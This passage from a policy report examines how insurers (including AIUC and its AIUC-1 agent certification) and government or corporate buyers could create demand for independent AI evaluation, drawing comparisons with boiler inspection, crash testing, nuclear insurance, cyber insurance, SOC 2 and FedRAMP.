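- independent accidents: *M*√(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about $16 million;
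- one shared fault: *nM*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about $158 million.

Here *n* is the number of clients and *p* is each client's chance of a catastrophe, which is 0.1%. If a test of the shared model halved that chance, the insurer would save $2.5 million a year, which would pay for a thorough evaluation. But the clients don't own the model, so the insurer would have to persuade the model's developer to grant access. It could more easily limit its total payout for any one fault, or exclude such faults.

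### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build a business on this mechanism. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, according to Tecnoandroid's *AIUC-1*. It raised $15 million in its first round from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reported a further $40 million in September 2026. Tecnoandroid's figures of about €34 million for the latest round and €47 million in total are consistent with those amounts.

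AIUC also wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The company seeking certification first looks for and fixes gaps in its safeguards, then undergoes testing and an audit.

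Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the Financial Stability Board. Sensiba, one of the auditors, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. AI runs and analyses the tests, and people make the final checks, according to Tecnoandroid. A certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every quarter and a full audit every year.

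The version of the standard released in July 2026 asks for different evidence for different risks:

| Risk | Main evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, or answers outside the agent's purpose | Tests at least every three months | Third party |
| Invented statements (hallucinations) | Tests at least every three months | Third party |
| Unauthorised use of software tools | Tests at least every three months | Third party |
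| Other serious risks that the company has identified | Tests at least every three months | Third party |
| Help with cyberattacks | Results of tests on the underlying model | The model's developer |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Results of tests on the underlying model | The model's developer |

This is close to what the worked example predicts. Outsiders repeatedly test for failures that could lead to ordinary claims, but AIUC-1 accepts developers' own results on the most catastrophic kinds of misuse. This is also practical, because a company that makes a refund agent cannot inspect the internals of the model it rents, and it would be wasteful for a hundred such companies each to test the same model for knowledge of weapons. As a result, however, the standard adds little independent evidence about those dangers.

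AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular agent deployment has adequate controls. A safe model can still do damage if someone gives it permission to issue unlimited refunds. Evaluating agents is therefore useful in its own right, but it does not replace examining the frontier model.

### The ElevenLabs policy and the size of the market

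ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to put an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy into effect. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). To qualify, ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company's announcement does not give the insurer's name, the coverage limit, the price or the number of tests the agents failed, so outsiders cannot tell how much confidence the insurer placed in the results.

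Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If an agent passes all *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 5,835 tests, that is about 0.05%. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If each had one conversation a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean about 1,500 failures a day. The real rate could be much lower because the tests were deliberately hostile, or higher if they missed a common situation. Most failures would be too minor to cause a claim. An insurer can accept that uncertainty when losses are small, but it matters much more if one failure could cost tens of millions of dollars.

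Agents on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements met, which makes it easier for its customers to get their own certificates. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, says that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. The low cost lets small companies get certified. However, a fault in the shared platform could affect all of the platform's customers, and their separate certificates could make the insurer's risks look more varied than they are.

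In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, began letting companies show their AIUC-1 certification in its public registry of security credentials. The registry lists three software companies as certified, UiPath (*STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*), Fieldguide and Alpharun. With ElevenLabs and Immobiliare.it, at least five companies are certified. The true number may be much larger, but fewer companies may be insured, because certification gives a company access to insurance but does not include it.

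Customers have deployed AI agents without this kind of insurance, so Neely's claim that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one" isn't true yet. ElevenLabs already had more than three million agents in use when it announced the first such policy. AIUC's cover may also be small compared with the losses the company warns about. Neely says AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, but the company claimed a maximum of $50 million in cover when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

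### Can AIUC judge its own customers?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser calls these incentives the most consequential question about the scheme. The company that wants a certificate chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business, an arrangement Zeltser compares to credit ratings paid for by the issuer. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

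Their reply depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 a year from a customer, and passing that customer's weak agent would add $400,000 to expected claims. If AIUC bears 10% of the claims, passing the agent costs it $40,000, which is less than it earns from the customer. It would have to bear more than 25% to lose money by passing the agent. AIUC says that established insurers back its policies. If they bear most of the losses, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to check its tests, and buyers should ask whether they check them.

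Some organisations that support the standard also helped write it. ElevenLabs contributes to its requirements for voice agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance is a technical contributor and hosts the registry. Both bring useful expertise, but because the Alliance contributes to the standard, the registry listing isn't an independent assessment of it. Companies now have a wider choice of auditors, including Schellman, the first to gain accreditation, and BSI, the British standards organisation, but every auditor still depends on AIUC for its accreditation.

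A certificate can also be too narrow for the person relying on it. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows count as part of it. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, and could add it to the standard. Zeltser advises buyers to check which version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. These checks are useful because an agent's underlying model may change between tests.

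AIUC acknowledges some of these problems. It disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 if many insurers start to use it, because a blind spot in its tests could then affect all of their prices at once.

### Performance cover and AI exclusions

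Other insurers tie their cover more directly to a test. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses AI systems and arranges cover for their failures. For example, a seller might promise that its software will detect 95% of fraudulent payments, and the insurer would pay if it detected fewer. The two sides must agree on a test before signing the policy, because the result determines whether a loss has occurred. These policies create dependable demand for evaluation, but only of things that are easy to measure.

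Harbor, a new company, raised $10 million to combine insurance with continuous measurement of AI agents' risks, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*. Continuous measurement could detect a change that a quarterly test misses, although the insurer would need access to the client's live systems.

Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover its failures by accident. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Some insurers have also asked regulators to approve their own exclusions.

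Excluding AI losses from general insurance policies can either create demand for evaluation or remove it. A company whose general policy already covers these losses has little reason to buy a specialised policy and take the test that comes with it. Once its insurer excludes them, the company might buy a specialised policy and have its agent tested, or it might go uninsured, in which case no insurer would have a reason to examine the agent. A rise in exclusions therefore does not by itself show that a market for evaluation is growing.

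Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly settle insurers' requests for exclusions "one way or the other". They also want governments to buy from frontier developers only if they have explicit cover for AI risks. The second measure would do more for evaluation, because a company can learn from a clear exclusion that it is uninsured and still not buy cover.

### Compulsory cover

Two of their co-authors, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, and Cristian Trout, whom the paper lists under AIUC, have gone further and argued for compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous systems. They would combine it with strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Compulsory insurance would prevent companies from going uninsured, and it would also bring AIUC more customers.

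Compulsory insurance would not necessarily produce good evaluations. A law that required only $50 million of cover would leave the incentives in the worked example unchanged. If the law required $600 million, halving the catastrophic risk would save the insurer $300,000 a year, but insurers might refuse to offer that much cover. The requirement would then prevent the firm from operating, and insurers would in effect decide who may develop AI. Insurers could also charge a very high premium without testing anything. To ensure that evaluations took place, the law would have to require them, or at least require premiums to reflect their results.

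Weil has also proposed using smaller accidents to charge developers for the catastrophes they risk. If a system caused limited harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court could add punitive damages for the part of the risk the developer could never pay for. In the worked example, that part is 0.1% × $9.45 billion, or $9.45 million a year. If related smaller accidents happen in 5% of years, the punitive damages for each would have to be $189 million for the developer to face the full expected cost.

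The idea is attractive because a court could collect the money while the firm still exists, and the firm would want tests that detect the underlying danger. But $189 million is about 38 times the $5 million loss, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. A court would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first.

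### Mutual insurance and a government backstop

Developers could instead set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear plant operators already share the cost of very large accidents in a similar way. If seven developers each promised to pay up to $500 million after an accident at any of them, victims could claim up to $3.5 billion. Halving one member's catastrophic risk would save the group $1.75 million a year on average, probably enough to pay for a yearly audit at Brundage and colleagues' moderate level. The members would also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer.

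If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, competitors would have access to each other's secrets and would control the body that chose their evaluators. Careful developers might refuse to share losses with a reckless one, which would leave the most dangerous company outside the scheme. A mutual could avoid some of these problems by hiring outside evaluators who answered to an independent board, but its members would still share an interest in standards that all of them could meet.

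According to TBPN Digest, Kvist expects catastrophe bonds to cover losses above the limits of ordinary insurance, with the government as insurer of last resort. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They would need to estimate the chance of that disaster, so they too might pay for evaluations.

A government backstop could make developers less careful if it were free. The table shows how each proposal would apply to the invented firm, assuming that the firm has $500 million in assets and that free government cover would protect those assets.

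| Arrangement | Most that private parties could lose | Their yearly saving if the catastrophic risk halves |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million policy | $550 million | $275,000 |
| Compulsory $600 million policy | $1.1 billion | $550,000 |
| Mutual of seven developers | $3.5 billion | $1.75 million |
| Free government cover above $50 million | $50 million | $25,000 |
| Government cover above $50 million, for an accurate fee | $50 million, plus the fee | $5 million |

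The last arrangement works because the government would charge the firm for the risk it passes on. An accurate fee would be 0.1% × $9.95 billion, or $9.95 million a year, and the firm could halve it by halving the risk. Trout has proposed a compulsory scheme of this kind, in which surveys of experts, including those who work for the developers, would help set the fee.

However, experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of such a rare event. If the true chance were somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, the fair fee could be anywhere from about $1 million to $99.5 million. Developers would lobby for the lower figure, and no record of past claims could settle the disagreement. A good evaluation might narrow the range, but only if the fee changed with its results.

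Compensation also cannot work if AI wipes out humanity because, as Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, nobody would be left to sue. Charging developers a fee in advance could still discourage them from taking that risk, but the government would have to set the fee without any past claims to base it on. To do so, it would need much the same evidence as it would to decide whether the developer could release the model at all.

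## What insurers achieved with boilers, cars, nuclear plants and cybersecurity

Insurers have paid for safety inspections since the 1860s, but their overall effect on safety is hard to judge because insurance can also make people careless. A factory owner whose policy covers explosions has less reason to replace a worn boiler, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore credits insurance with a net safety benefit only if insurers' efforts prevent more harm than this carelessness causes.

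### Boilers and fire

Steam boilers exploded often in the mid-nineteenth century. Members of a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and insurers a reason to do them well. Their idea led to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866. Munich Re, which now owns the company, says the financial cover was secondary to preventing accidents.

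Owners paid for the inspections through their premiums. In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, according to a contemporary report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). Of these defects, 163 were dangerous, or about one for every six boilers. The inspectors looked inside only about a third of the boilers that month, and about a quarter in an earlier month covered by Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But they found fractured and burned plates that could have caused explosions, so they very probably prevented some.

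Nobody can say how many boiler explosions insurers prevented. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but steel also replaced wrought iron in their construction. Hartford wrote construction standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them the next year, according to a timeline from the National Board, an inspectors' organisation. After an accident in 1906, the Massachusetts legislature endorsed rules that limited boiler pressure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then produced a full boiler code in 1914, although some manufacturers and railway managers opposed it, as ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes. An insurance engineer sat on the code committee, so insurers also influenced some of the improvements that came through law.

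Comparing explosions in insured and uninsured boilers would not fully settle the question either, because careful owners were probably more willing to accept inspections, and their boilers might have exploded less often anyway.

Fire insurers backed the early work of Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electric wiring was a new cause of fires. One laboratory could test a switch for every insurer, which was much cheaper than each insurer testing it separately. Manufacturers later paid for the tests themselves. Here too, wiring and building codes improved over the same period, so the laboratory's effect is difficult to isolate.

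### Cars

American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings. The institute can buy the cars it tests, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's money or permission. But an AI evaluator depends on the developer for access to anything beyond the public product.

The institute also doesn't require anything of individual drivers. It relies on car buyers to notice the ratings and on manufacturers to respond by changing their designs. This is more like a group of insurers paying for a shared public benchmark than an insurer inspecting a customer before offering cover.

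The institute's own comparisons have found lower death rates in well-rated cars than in poorly rated ones. Those comparisons matter because a manufacturer could design a car to do well in the test without making it much safer on the road. But cautious drivers may prefer well-rated cars, which could explain part of the difference in death rates.

Suppose the ratings are worthless. Each year 20 of every million cautious drivers die, and 60 of every million reckless ones, whatever they drive. If three quarters of the people in well-rated cars are cautious, and only one quarter of those in poorly rated cars, the death rates per million are:

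- well-rated cars: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30;
- poorly rated cars: 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50.

The well-rated cars appear to be 40% safer even though their design makes no difference. Researchers can remove much of this bias by comparing people who were in similar crashes, because how often each driver crashes then no longer matters. Differences in age, seat-belt use and speed could still distort the result. A real benefit is also physically plausible, since a stronger passenger compartment protects cautious and reckless drivers alike.

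Insurance would account for only part of any proven benefit from better car design, because governments also set safety standards. Insurers influenced some of those standards. Trout cites the airbag, which insurers promoted and then lobbied the government to require. Insurers may therefore have improved safety more by supporting a rule for every car than they could have through discounts for their own customers.

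### Nuclear plants

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants after the Second World War without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover compulsory and limited the operators' liability. The operator of each large reactor must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 participating reactors have to contribute up to $158.021 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to $7.901 million. The total available for one accident is

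$500 million + 95 × ($158.021 million + $7.901 million) ≈ $16.26 billion

These figures come from the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The total is also the limit on liability, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. A company with one reactor could therefore owe about $166 million for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how other companies run their reactors.

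After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Dues from INPO's 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. They compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than federal rules, then give the operator a written report and a numerical score.

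INPO does not publish these reports, but with its members' permission, it sends them to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures damage to their plants. NEIL checks the reports for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member. INPO says its evaluations also affect members' insurance rates, so a poor evaluation can cost an operator money even without an accident.

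Another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), provides the liability cover and inspects sites itself. It can add a surcharge to the premium of a plant that does badly. According to Trout, ANI's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. ANI also reinsures some of NEIL's property cover, so it would pay for part of the damage to a plant as well as for claims from the public.

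These arrangements support far more evaluation than frontier AI has. INPO has about 375 permanent and borrowed staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of frontier AI safety evaluation has a similar number, a few hundred people. INPO's budget is about $1.2 million a year for each of the 95 reactors, although some of that money pays for international work. In 2025, INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments.

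INPO reports that the typical American plant is now able to produce over 93% of its maximum output, a measure known as its capability factor. Radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest recorded levels. Insurance was only one of the influences on this impressive improvement over 45 years. The industry founded INPO after a serious accident, while a presidential commission was investigating and operators had reason to fear tougher regulation. The NRC also inspects the plants and can enforce its rules, whereas INPO's final sanction is to suspend a company's membership. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of violations that a member fails to report.

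INPO is also not independent in the sense used for AI evaluators. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of its members. The borrowed inspectors know the technology well, but they later return to companies that INPO will evaluate. Utilities have accepted this partly because most of them, unlike AI developers, do not compete directly.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear insurers judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's main study had estimated once in 20,000, or 50 times less often. A 1992 retrospective study, which Trout cites, found that the insurers had been closer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, because its study came out in 1975 and the estimate from premiums came two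 years after the Three Mile Island accident. High premiums can also include a margin for uncertainty or profit. Still, the insurers seem to have avoided the government's excessive optimism about a very rare event.

### Cybersecurity

Most cyber insurers long relied on questionnaires in which companies described their own security, perhaps partly because premiums were too low to cover testing. According to Trout, a typical cyber premium is between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit, so a company with $1 million of cover pays $500 to $5,000 a year. An insurer that spent $20,000 on a proper security test would lose money on that customer even if it never paid a claim.

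Insurers could also make good profits without inspections. In 2017, two large attacks cost insurers about $60 million (WannaCry) and $3 billion (NotPetya). Cyber insurers' loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, was still 32.4% that year, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for.

Cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as criminals used more ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Insurers raised prices and began to demand particular safeguards. Some refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This is the best example of cyber insurers changing what their customers do. Multi-factor authentication is cheap, easy to describe and useful against stolen passwords, so an insurer can require it without knowing much else about a company.

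Loss ratios later came down, but they can fall without any improvement in security. If claims stay at $70 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $200 million, the loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%. Insurers can also lower it by excluding the largest attacks from coverage. Trout reports that premiums eventually returned to pre-pandemic levels, which suggests that claims did fall. He attributes the surge mainly to COVID-19, when companies rushed into remote work. If he is right, claims might have fallen afterwards even if insurers had not demanded any security measures.

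Cyber insurance also shows that insurers can make money without being able to tell careful customers from careless ones. Trout argues that insurers set prices well for the market as a whole, but acknowledges that this is weak evidence that they price each company correctly. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work he discusses, expect AI insurers to have the same trouble and to rely on crude features such as a company's size and industry. If two companies of the same size pay the same premium, neither gains much from a good security test.

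Some of the most serious attacks hardly affect insurers. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 alarmed governments, but most of its losses were uninsured, so insurers had little financial reason to prevent another like it.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm in this way. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers have better information about safety than governments in several areas, and could create better incentives. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they point out that an insurer collects data on thousands of accidents and loses money if it misjudges them, whereas government regulators are not paid for performance. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, competition is key to insurers' motivation to reduce risks.

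Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply that this greatly overstates what insurers do. They argue that insurers' safety measures nearly always just limit the moral hazard that insurance creates. Critics also point out that competition can weaken insurers' standards, because an insurer with demanding conditions may lose customers to one that asks fewer questions. Some insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share. Others have encouraged customers to complete checklists that protect them in court but do little for safety.

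*Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz, 2026) reports that by August 2023 only 14 of California's 102 home insurers offered a discount for protecting an individual property against wildfire, and 15 offered one for protective work by a whole community. Yet several studies estimate that clearing and deliberately burning vegetation across a community could reduce insurers' losses by 40% to 60% in many regions. California now requires discounts, but independent assessments have found them too small to change what most homeowners do.

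Schwarcz attributes this partly to policies lasting only a year and covering one house at a time. An insurer that paid to clear a forest would also protect its competitors' customers, and might lose its own customers before it recovered the cost. An insurer that paid for shared methods of evaluating AI would face the same problem. Car insurers overcame it by sharing the cost of the institute's crash tests.

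*The Dark Side of Insurance* makes the more radical objection that insurers as a group need risk to continue, because nobody would pay to insure a perfectly safe world, even though a single insurer gains in the short term when its customers have fewer accidents. If that shared interest decided how insurers behave, we would expect joint insurance bodies to be especially bad for safety. The car insurers' institute is a strong counterexample, though insurers might be less enthusiastic about a measure that removed most of their business.

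Examples alone cannot settle this dispute because, as Trout notes, both sides, himself included, have mostly collected cases that support their own views. The critics are right that the successes do not justify leaving safety to insurers in general, but Hartford's record with dangerous boilers is good evidence that insurers sometimes do more than offset moral hazard. It is more useful to ask why some cases were more successful than others.

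### When insurers can improve safety

The cases differ in how easily an inspector can find the danger, who can afford the inspection, and what happens to a company that refuses to be inspected.

| | Boilers | Cars | Nuclear plants | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well can inspectors find the danger? | Well, because cracks and burns are visible | Well, because a crash test can be repeated | Fairly well, with regular access | Less well, because attackers change their methods |
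| Who can afford the checks? | One insurer, from premiums | Insurers together | Operators together, through dues | Few insurers, except for very large customers |
| What if a company refuses? | It could go uninsured, until states made rules | The institute can buy the car anyway | It needs insurance and a licence to operate | It may find a less demanding insurer |

Companies that sell AI agents are much like cyber insurance customers. There may soon be thousands of them, most will buy small policies, and criminals will adapt to common defences. Insurers such as AIUC can require simple safeguards and cheap automated tests, which could prevent many ordinary failures, but they are unlikely to pay for deep inspections of each customer.

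Frontier developers are more like nuclear operators, because there are few of them and one accident could damage them all. Their premiums could also pay for much more expensive checks. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost a frontier developer 6% to 10% of the limit each year. For a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million, enough to pay for a moderate-level audit many times over. He expects insurers would probably not offer cover above about $500 million.

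Trout would therefore require the leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. He would bar them from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner. The developers could form a mutual insurer, or the government could make insurers share the risk, as nuclear insurers do through ANI. Trout works for AIUC but says the company did not fund this research.

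His proposal would give AI evaluation the money and compulsory cover that nuclear evaluation has, but not a regulator like the NRC, which can act on a dangerous plant even if an insurer is willing to cover it. American frontier developers need no comparable licence, so they would face much less pressure than nuclear operators to act on insurers' findings they disliked.

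## Procurement: buyers who require an evaluation before they sign

Customers can require an evaluation from any company that wants to sell to them, whereas insurers can require one only from companies that want cover. Governments and large firms buy a great deal of AI, but so far most of them accept what the vendor tells them.

### Conditions, points and questions

Suppose a city wants an AI system to sort applications for housing benefit. It could make an independent evaluation a condition of the contract, award extra points in the tender to vendors that have one, or ask vendors to disclose what testing they have done.

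Requiring an evaluation as a condition of the contract creates the strongest demand, because a vendor without one loses the whole contract. The requirement can also drive away good vendors. A small company that expects to earn $100,000 from the contract won't spend $300,000 on an evaluation unless other customers want the same one.

Extra points for an evaluation give vendors a stronger incentive on larger contracts. Suppose the city gives each bidder 40 × (lowest price ÷ its own price) points for price, and 5 points for an independent evaluation. A vendor with an evaluation could charge about 14% more than the lowest bidder, lose 5 points on price and still tie. That 14% is worth about $1.4 million on a $10 million contract but only about $143,000 on a $1 million one. A $300,000 evaluation would pay for itself only on contracts above about $2.1 million.

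A request for disclosure creates the least demand for independent evaluation, since a vendor can truthfully answer that it tested the system itself. Disclosure still helps a buyer who is willing to reject vendors with poor answers.

The buyer also has to say who may do the evaluation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of September 2026 does not define who qualifies, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her point is fair, although she runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter qualifications.

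### Governments that buy the evaluation itself

A government can also pay to evaluate a model it has no plans to use. UK AISI does much of this work with its own staff. The EU AI Office, which enforces the European rules on general-purpose models, invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

In the United States, CAISI has worked since February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to developers. Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government provides subject expertise and interprets the results. Scale AI says that, under the original agreement, developers would take part voluntarily and choose whether to share their results with the government. The government may therefore never see how a worrying model performed on a test it helped to design.

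Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government choose the most serious risks, commission outside evaluators in advance, and get early access to models through formal agreements. The plan would need no new law, but a developer could refuse to sign. Scale would be an obvious candidate for the commissions, but its own independence is a problem because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

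A government that commissions an evaluation can ask questions that no customer would pay to answer, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But commissioning buys only the evaluator's time. Requiring an evaluation as a condition of purchase can also secure access to the model, because the vendor wants the sale.

### The cost of 200 separate checks

If 200 hospitals are considering the same AI system and each spends $50,000 on its own checks, they spend $10 million in total. One thorough audit might cost $1 million, or $5,000 per hospital if they split the bill, and the auditor could ask for internal records that no single hospital would get to see.

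No hospital will commission that audit alone, because it would cost the hospital $1 million and save it $50,000. The hospitals could share the bill, but each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the report. They would also have to agree on the questions, the auditor and who may see the results.

The vendor is better placed to buy the audit, since it already deals with all 200 hospitals. If each hospital that accepts the report will pay up to $50,000 more for the system, the vendor recovers its money once 20 of them accept it. But the vendor cannot know in advance what they will accept. One hospital may want tests on children's records, and another may reject the auditor. With a common standard, the vendor knows which audit to buy and the hospitals have a reason to trust it.

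The hospitals would save less than the full $9 million, because each uses the system differently. If each still had to spend $15,000 on testing it with its own patients and staff, the total cost would be $4 million and the saving $6 million. A fault that the shared audit misses could also affect all 200 hospitals.

### What government buyers ask for now

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Someone who did not develop the system must review the agency's assessment, but that person can work for the agency. An agency without access to the underlying model can test it by sending it queries, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

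M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchases. It tells agencies to secure terms that let them test and monitor what they buy, and to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires vendors of large language models to follow principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies judge compliance mainly from the vendor's own documents, such as its acceptable use policy and system card. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, proposed contract terms that would let the government run its own tests.

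European guidance is less strict. A British procurement policy note includes optional questions that departments can use to ask suppliers to disclose their use of AI. The European Union's model contract clauses for buying AI go further and give the buyer a right to audit the supplier. But the clauses are optional for public bodies, and the right is of little use to a town council that cannot afford an auditor.

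Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an outside certification body audits how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly follow-up audits. Anthropic has held one since January 2025. The certificate covers the organisation's management process, so a company could carefully record a risk, decide to accept it and still earn one. A buyer who asks for the certificate learns that someone has checked the company's procedures, but learns very little about what the model can do.

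| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Tests and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | No; the agency can do both |
| M-25-22 | Contract terms that allow testing and monitoring | No |
| M-26-04 | Vendor documents and a promise to follow two principles | No |
| British policy note | Answers to optional questions | No |
| EU model clauses | Documentation and duties on the supplier | Only if the buyer uses its right to audit |
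| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | Yes, but the certifier does not test the model's capabilities |

The American government is therefore creating demand for testing by its own agencies, which may be valuable, but hardly any for independent evaluators. It has created much more demand for independent evaluation of the security of its suppliers' computer systems.

### SOC 2 reports

Companies that store their customers' data online often have to show a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign. For the report, an accounting firm examines the controls that protect the data and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. A small software company typically pays tens of thousands of dollars for a report.

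No general law requires these reports. They spread because corporate buyers were sending vendors long security questionnaires, and one report could answer many of the questions in hundreds of them. This is similar to the hospital example. Supply could also expand easily because any licensed accounting firm with competent staff could enter the market.

The vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm, and has a large say in which systems and controls the report covers. When customers only check that a report exists, as many do, the vendor has little reason to pay for a strict firm. The same problem arises with uninformed buyers of AI evaluations. Accountants' professional rules and reviews by other firms provide some protection.

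Accountants are now extending this business to AI. The American Institute of CPAs, which owns the SOC 2 framework, has begun to offer these examinations together with AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai.

### FedRAMP

The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same cloud service. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor, and once the government has authorised the service, other agencies can reuse the evidence. FedRAMP recognises about 40 assessment firms. Estimates from agencies and cloud companies of the cost of an authorisation range from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

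Authorisation often took a year or more, mainly because companies generally had to find an agency willing to sponsor them and then wait for officials to review a large file of evidence. A shortage of assessors mattered less, since more assessors would have sent more files to the same officials. In 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence.

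Reuse has also proved difficult in practice. Defence contractors that keep sensitive data with a cloud provider must show that the provider has FedRAMP authorisation or something equivalent. The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits assessors for the Pentagon's scheme, complains that contractors must work out for themselves whether a provider counts as a cloud service. It wants the Pentagon to accept other certificates where relevant, including SOC 2 reports.

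### The Pentagon's attempt to create an assessment industry

The closest parallel to an independent evaluation requirement for AI is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive information. Since 2016 the government had required contractors to take specified security measures, but had largely trusted them to comply. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently take these measures, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

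CMMC was designed to make contractors prove that they followed the underlying rules, and it added little to the rules themselves. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Those with more sensitive defence information must meet 110 requirements, and under the full scheme most would need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. Government assessors examine the companies with the most critical information.

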